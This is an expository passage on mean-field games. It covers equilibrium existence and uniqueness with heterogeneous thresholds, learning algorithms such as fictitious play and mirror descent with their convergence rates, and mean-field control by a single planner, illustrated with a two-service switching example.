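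*Kernel-Based Heterogeneous Mean Field Games on a Continuum Type Space* (2026) uses this idea when each type responds to its own weighted average of the others. It proves existence by applying Schauder's theorem to the path of these averages, and proves uniqueness separately with a calculation on the difference between two equilibria. A graphon is a common way to specify the weights. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games* (2025) defines it as a symmetric function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of players. *Heterogeneous Mean Field Games and Local Well-posedness* (2025) lets each player respond to the distributions of all types at once and proves existence and uniqueness locally.

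Variety does less to make the equilibrium unique here than it did for best responders. Suppose that being on A at time T is worth 4(x̄ − θ) more than being on B, that the thresholds θ are spread uniformly from 0.2 to 0.8, and that half of every type starts on A. The equilibrium is then unique for T up to about 0.97, compared with 0.5 when everybody has threshold 0.5. At T = 2 there are again three equilibria, which end with 9%, 50% and 91% of agents on A. Multiple equilibria arise because forecasts can be self-fulfilling, even when thresholds differ, if agents have enough time to act on the forecasts.

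### Learning an equilibrium in training time

An equilibrium path satisfies the two equations, but the equations don't describe how agents come to expect that path. One answer is to use a model in which agents don't forecast. In *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games*, players adopt whole policies by a revision protocol, and the joint distribution of states and policies follows a Lipschitz continuous forward equation with exactly one solution.

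In learning algorithms for mean-field games, agents instead play the whole game, from time 0 to T, many times. The state is the population's entire path, or everyone's entire plan, and it changes from round to round. This again gives a forward equation, but in training time rather than time within the game.

Responding only to the last round can fail to reach the equilibrium, even when it is unique. With the congestion reward, T = 2 and an even start, a forecast of 51% on A makes slightly more people leave A than join it, so the next forecast is more than 1 percentage point below 50%. The forecasts end up alternating between about 93% and 7%.

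Fictitious play avoids this by averaging. Elie, Pérolat and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games*, describe a version in which agents respond to the average of all earlier paths. If X_n is the average after n rounds and B(X) is the path that results when everybody plans optimally against X, then

X_{n+1} = X_n + (B(X_n) − X_n)/(n + 1).

In continuous training time s, this becomes dX/ds = (B(X) − X)/s. This is the best response dynamic when time is measured as log s and each strategy is a whole plan. If B is Lipschitz continuous, as in the two-service game, each initial guess leads to exactly one training trajectory.

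The usual measure of progress is exploitability, the amount an average agent could gain by changing its plan while the population's path stays the same. Between training times s and s + ds, the population moves a fraction ds/s of the way to the best response. If payoffs stayed fixed, exploitability would fall by the same fraction. Under monotonicity, payoffs shift against the plans that more agents are adopting, so exploitability falls at least this fast and is at most a constant divided by s. *Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (2026) proves this rate for several interacting populations of risk-averse agents.

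Without monotonicity, the first forecast can determine the outcome. In the coordination game that starts with 70% on A, fictitious play in continuous training time leads to 96% on A if the first forecast is above 43%, and to 11% if it is below.

In mirror descent, agents keep a score for each action in each situation. Each round, they add to it the payoff they would expect from taking that action and then continuing with their current plan, and they choose by softmax of the scores, so they don't need to find a best plan every round. Pérolat and colleagues proved in 2021 that this converges in continuous training time under monotonicity assumptions. Convergence in discrete rounds also requires small enough steps. The drivers in Bielawski and colleagues' model follow a one-period version of mirror descent, and their traffic becomes chaotic at high learning rates even though their game is monotone.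 *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) treats both algorithms as complements to methods that solve an optimisation problem directly.

### Convergence results from 2026

*Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues, 2026) gives a convergence rate for discrete iterations. Simple gradient steps can circle an equilibrium without reaching it, so the algorithm takes a trial step, evaluates costs at the trial point, and uses those costs for the actual step. It treats the forward equation as a constraint that the iterates may violate. At the end, it keeps the average plan and recomputes the distribution that this plan produces.

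After K iterations, no agent can gain more than a constant times 1/√K by deviating, so reducing this gain tenfold may take a hundred times as many iterations. The result requires bounded, Lipschitz continuous costs that satisfy Lasry–Lions monotonicity. It also requires switching dynamics that don't depend on the population, which allows the same kind of cancellation as in the uniqueness proof. For finitely many states and actions, the initial guess must also give every option some weight. Monotone games can have more than one equilibrium when switching costs aren't strictly convex, so a small gain from deviating doesn't guarantee that the path is close to a particular equilibrium. Under a stronger form of monotonicity, all equilibria share one path, and Bayraktar and colleagues prove that the average path converges to it if a suitable value function exists.

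*Learning Controls in Mean Field Games* (Meynard, 2026) assumes that the game has a potential, rather than monotonicity. In its version of fictitious play, agents average past actions instead of past distributions. The process converges to the set of equilibria in a weak sense, even if random shocks hit all agents at once. Costs must be convex in an agent's own position and action, but need not be convex in the distribution. Meynard does not prove a rate of convergence, and the limit may depend on the first guess.

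*Bench-MFG* (2026), a set of test problems for games in which the population has settled into a constant distribution, reports that fictitious play also converged in some non-monotone games that neither kind of theorem covers. Mirror descent often reached low exploitability on the hand-designed problems, particularly those with cycles.

### When one planner chooses for everyone

In mean-field control, a single planner chooses the switching rates of all agents to maximise their average payoff. The planner accounts for how these rates change the population's path, which an agent in a mean-field game takes as given. Proving that a solution exists therefore means proving that a maximum exists, with no need for self-fulfilling forecasts.

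In the two-service game with the coordination reward, T = 2 and an even start, the planner moves 98% of the population to one service, compared with 93% in the two equilibria where people coordinate. The average payoff, after switching costs, is 0.60 for the planner, 0.55 in those equilibria and 0 if nobody moves. People switch too little in equilibrium because they ignore the benefit to those already on the larger service. Doubling the final reward would lead them to the planner's solution, provided they expected that outcome. The planner's solution isn't unique either, because it makes no difference which service everybody joins.

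A planner who improves a plan in small steps may not find the maximum. Meynard proves that gradient descent on a planner's problem converges to an equilibrium of the associated potential game, which need not be optimal for the planner. In the two-service game, the plan in which nobody moves is such an equilibrium. Switching a little in one direction has no first-order effect on the average payoff, so a planner who starts with this plan and follows only the gradient never changes it.

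Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, restate the planner's problem as a decision process whose state is the whole distribution. The planner observes the current distribution and chooses a rule for all agents, and the population then moves to the next distribution. Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve problems in this form, but the number of states grows quickly. With five strategies and shares rounded to the nearest percent, there are about 4.6 million distributions, even if the planner treats all agents as one type.
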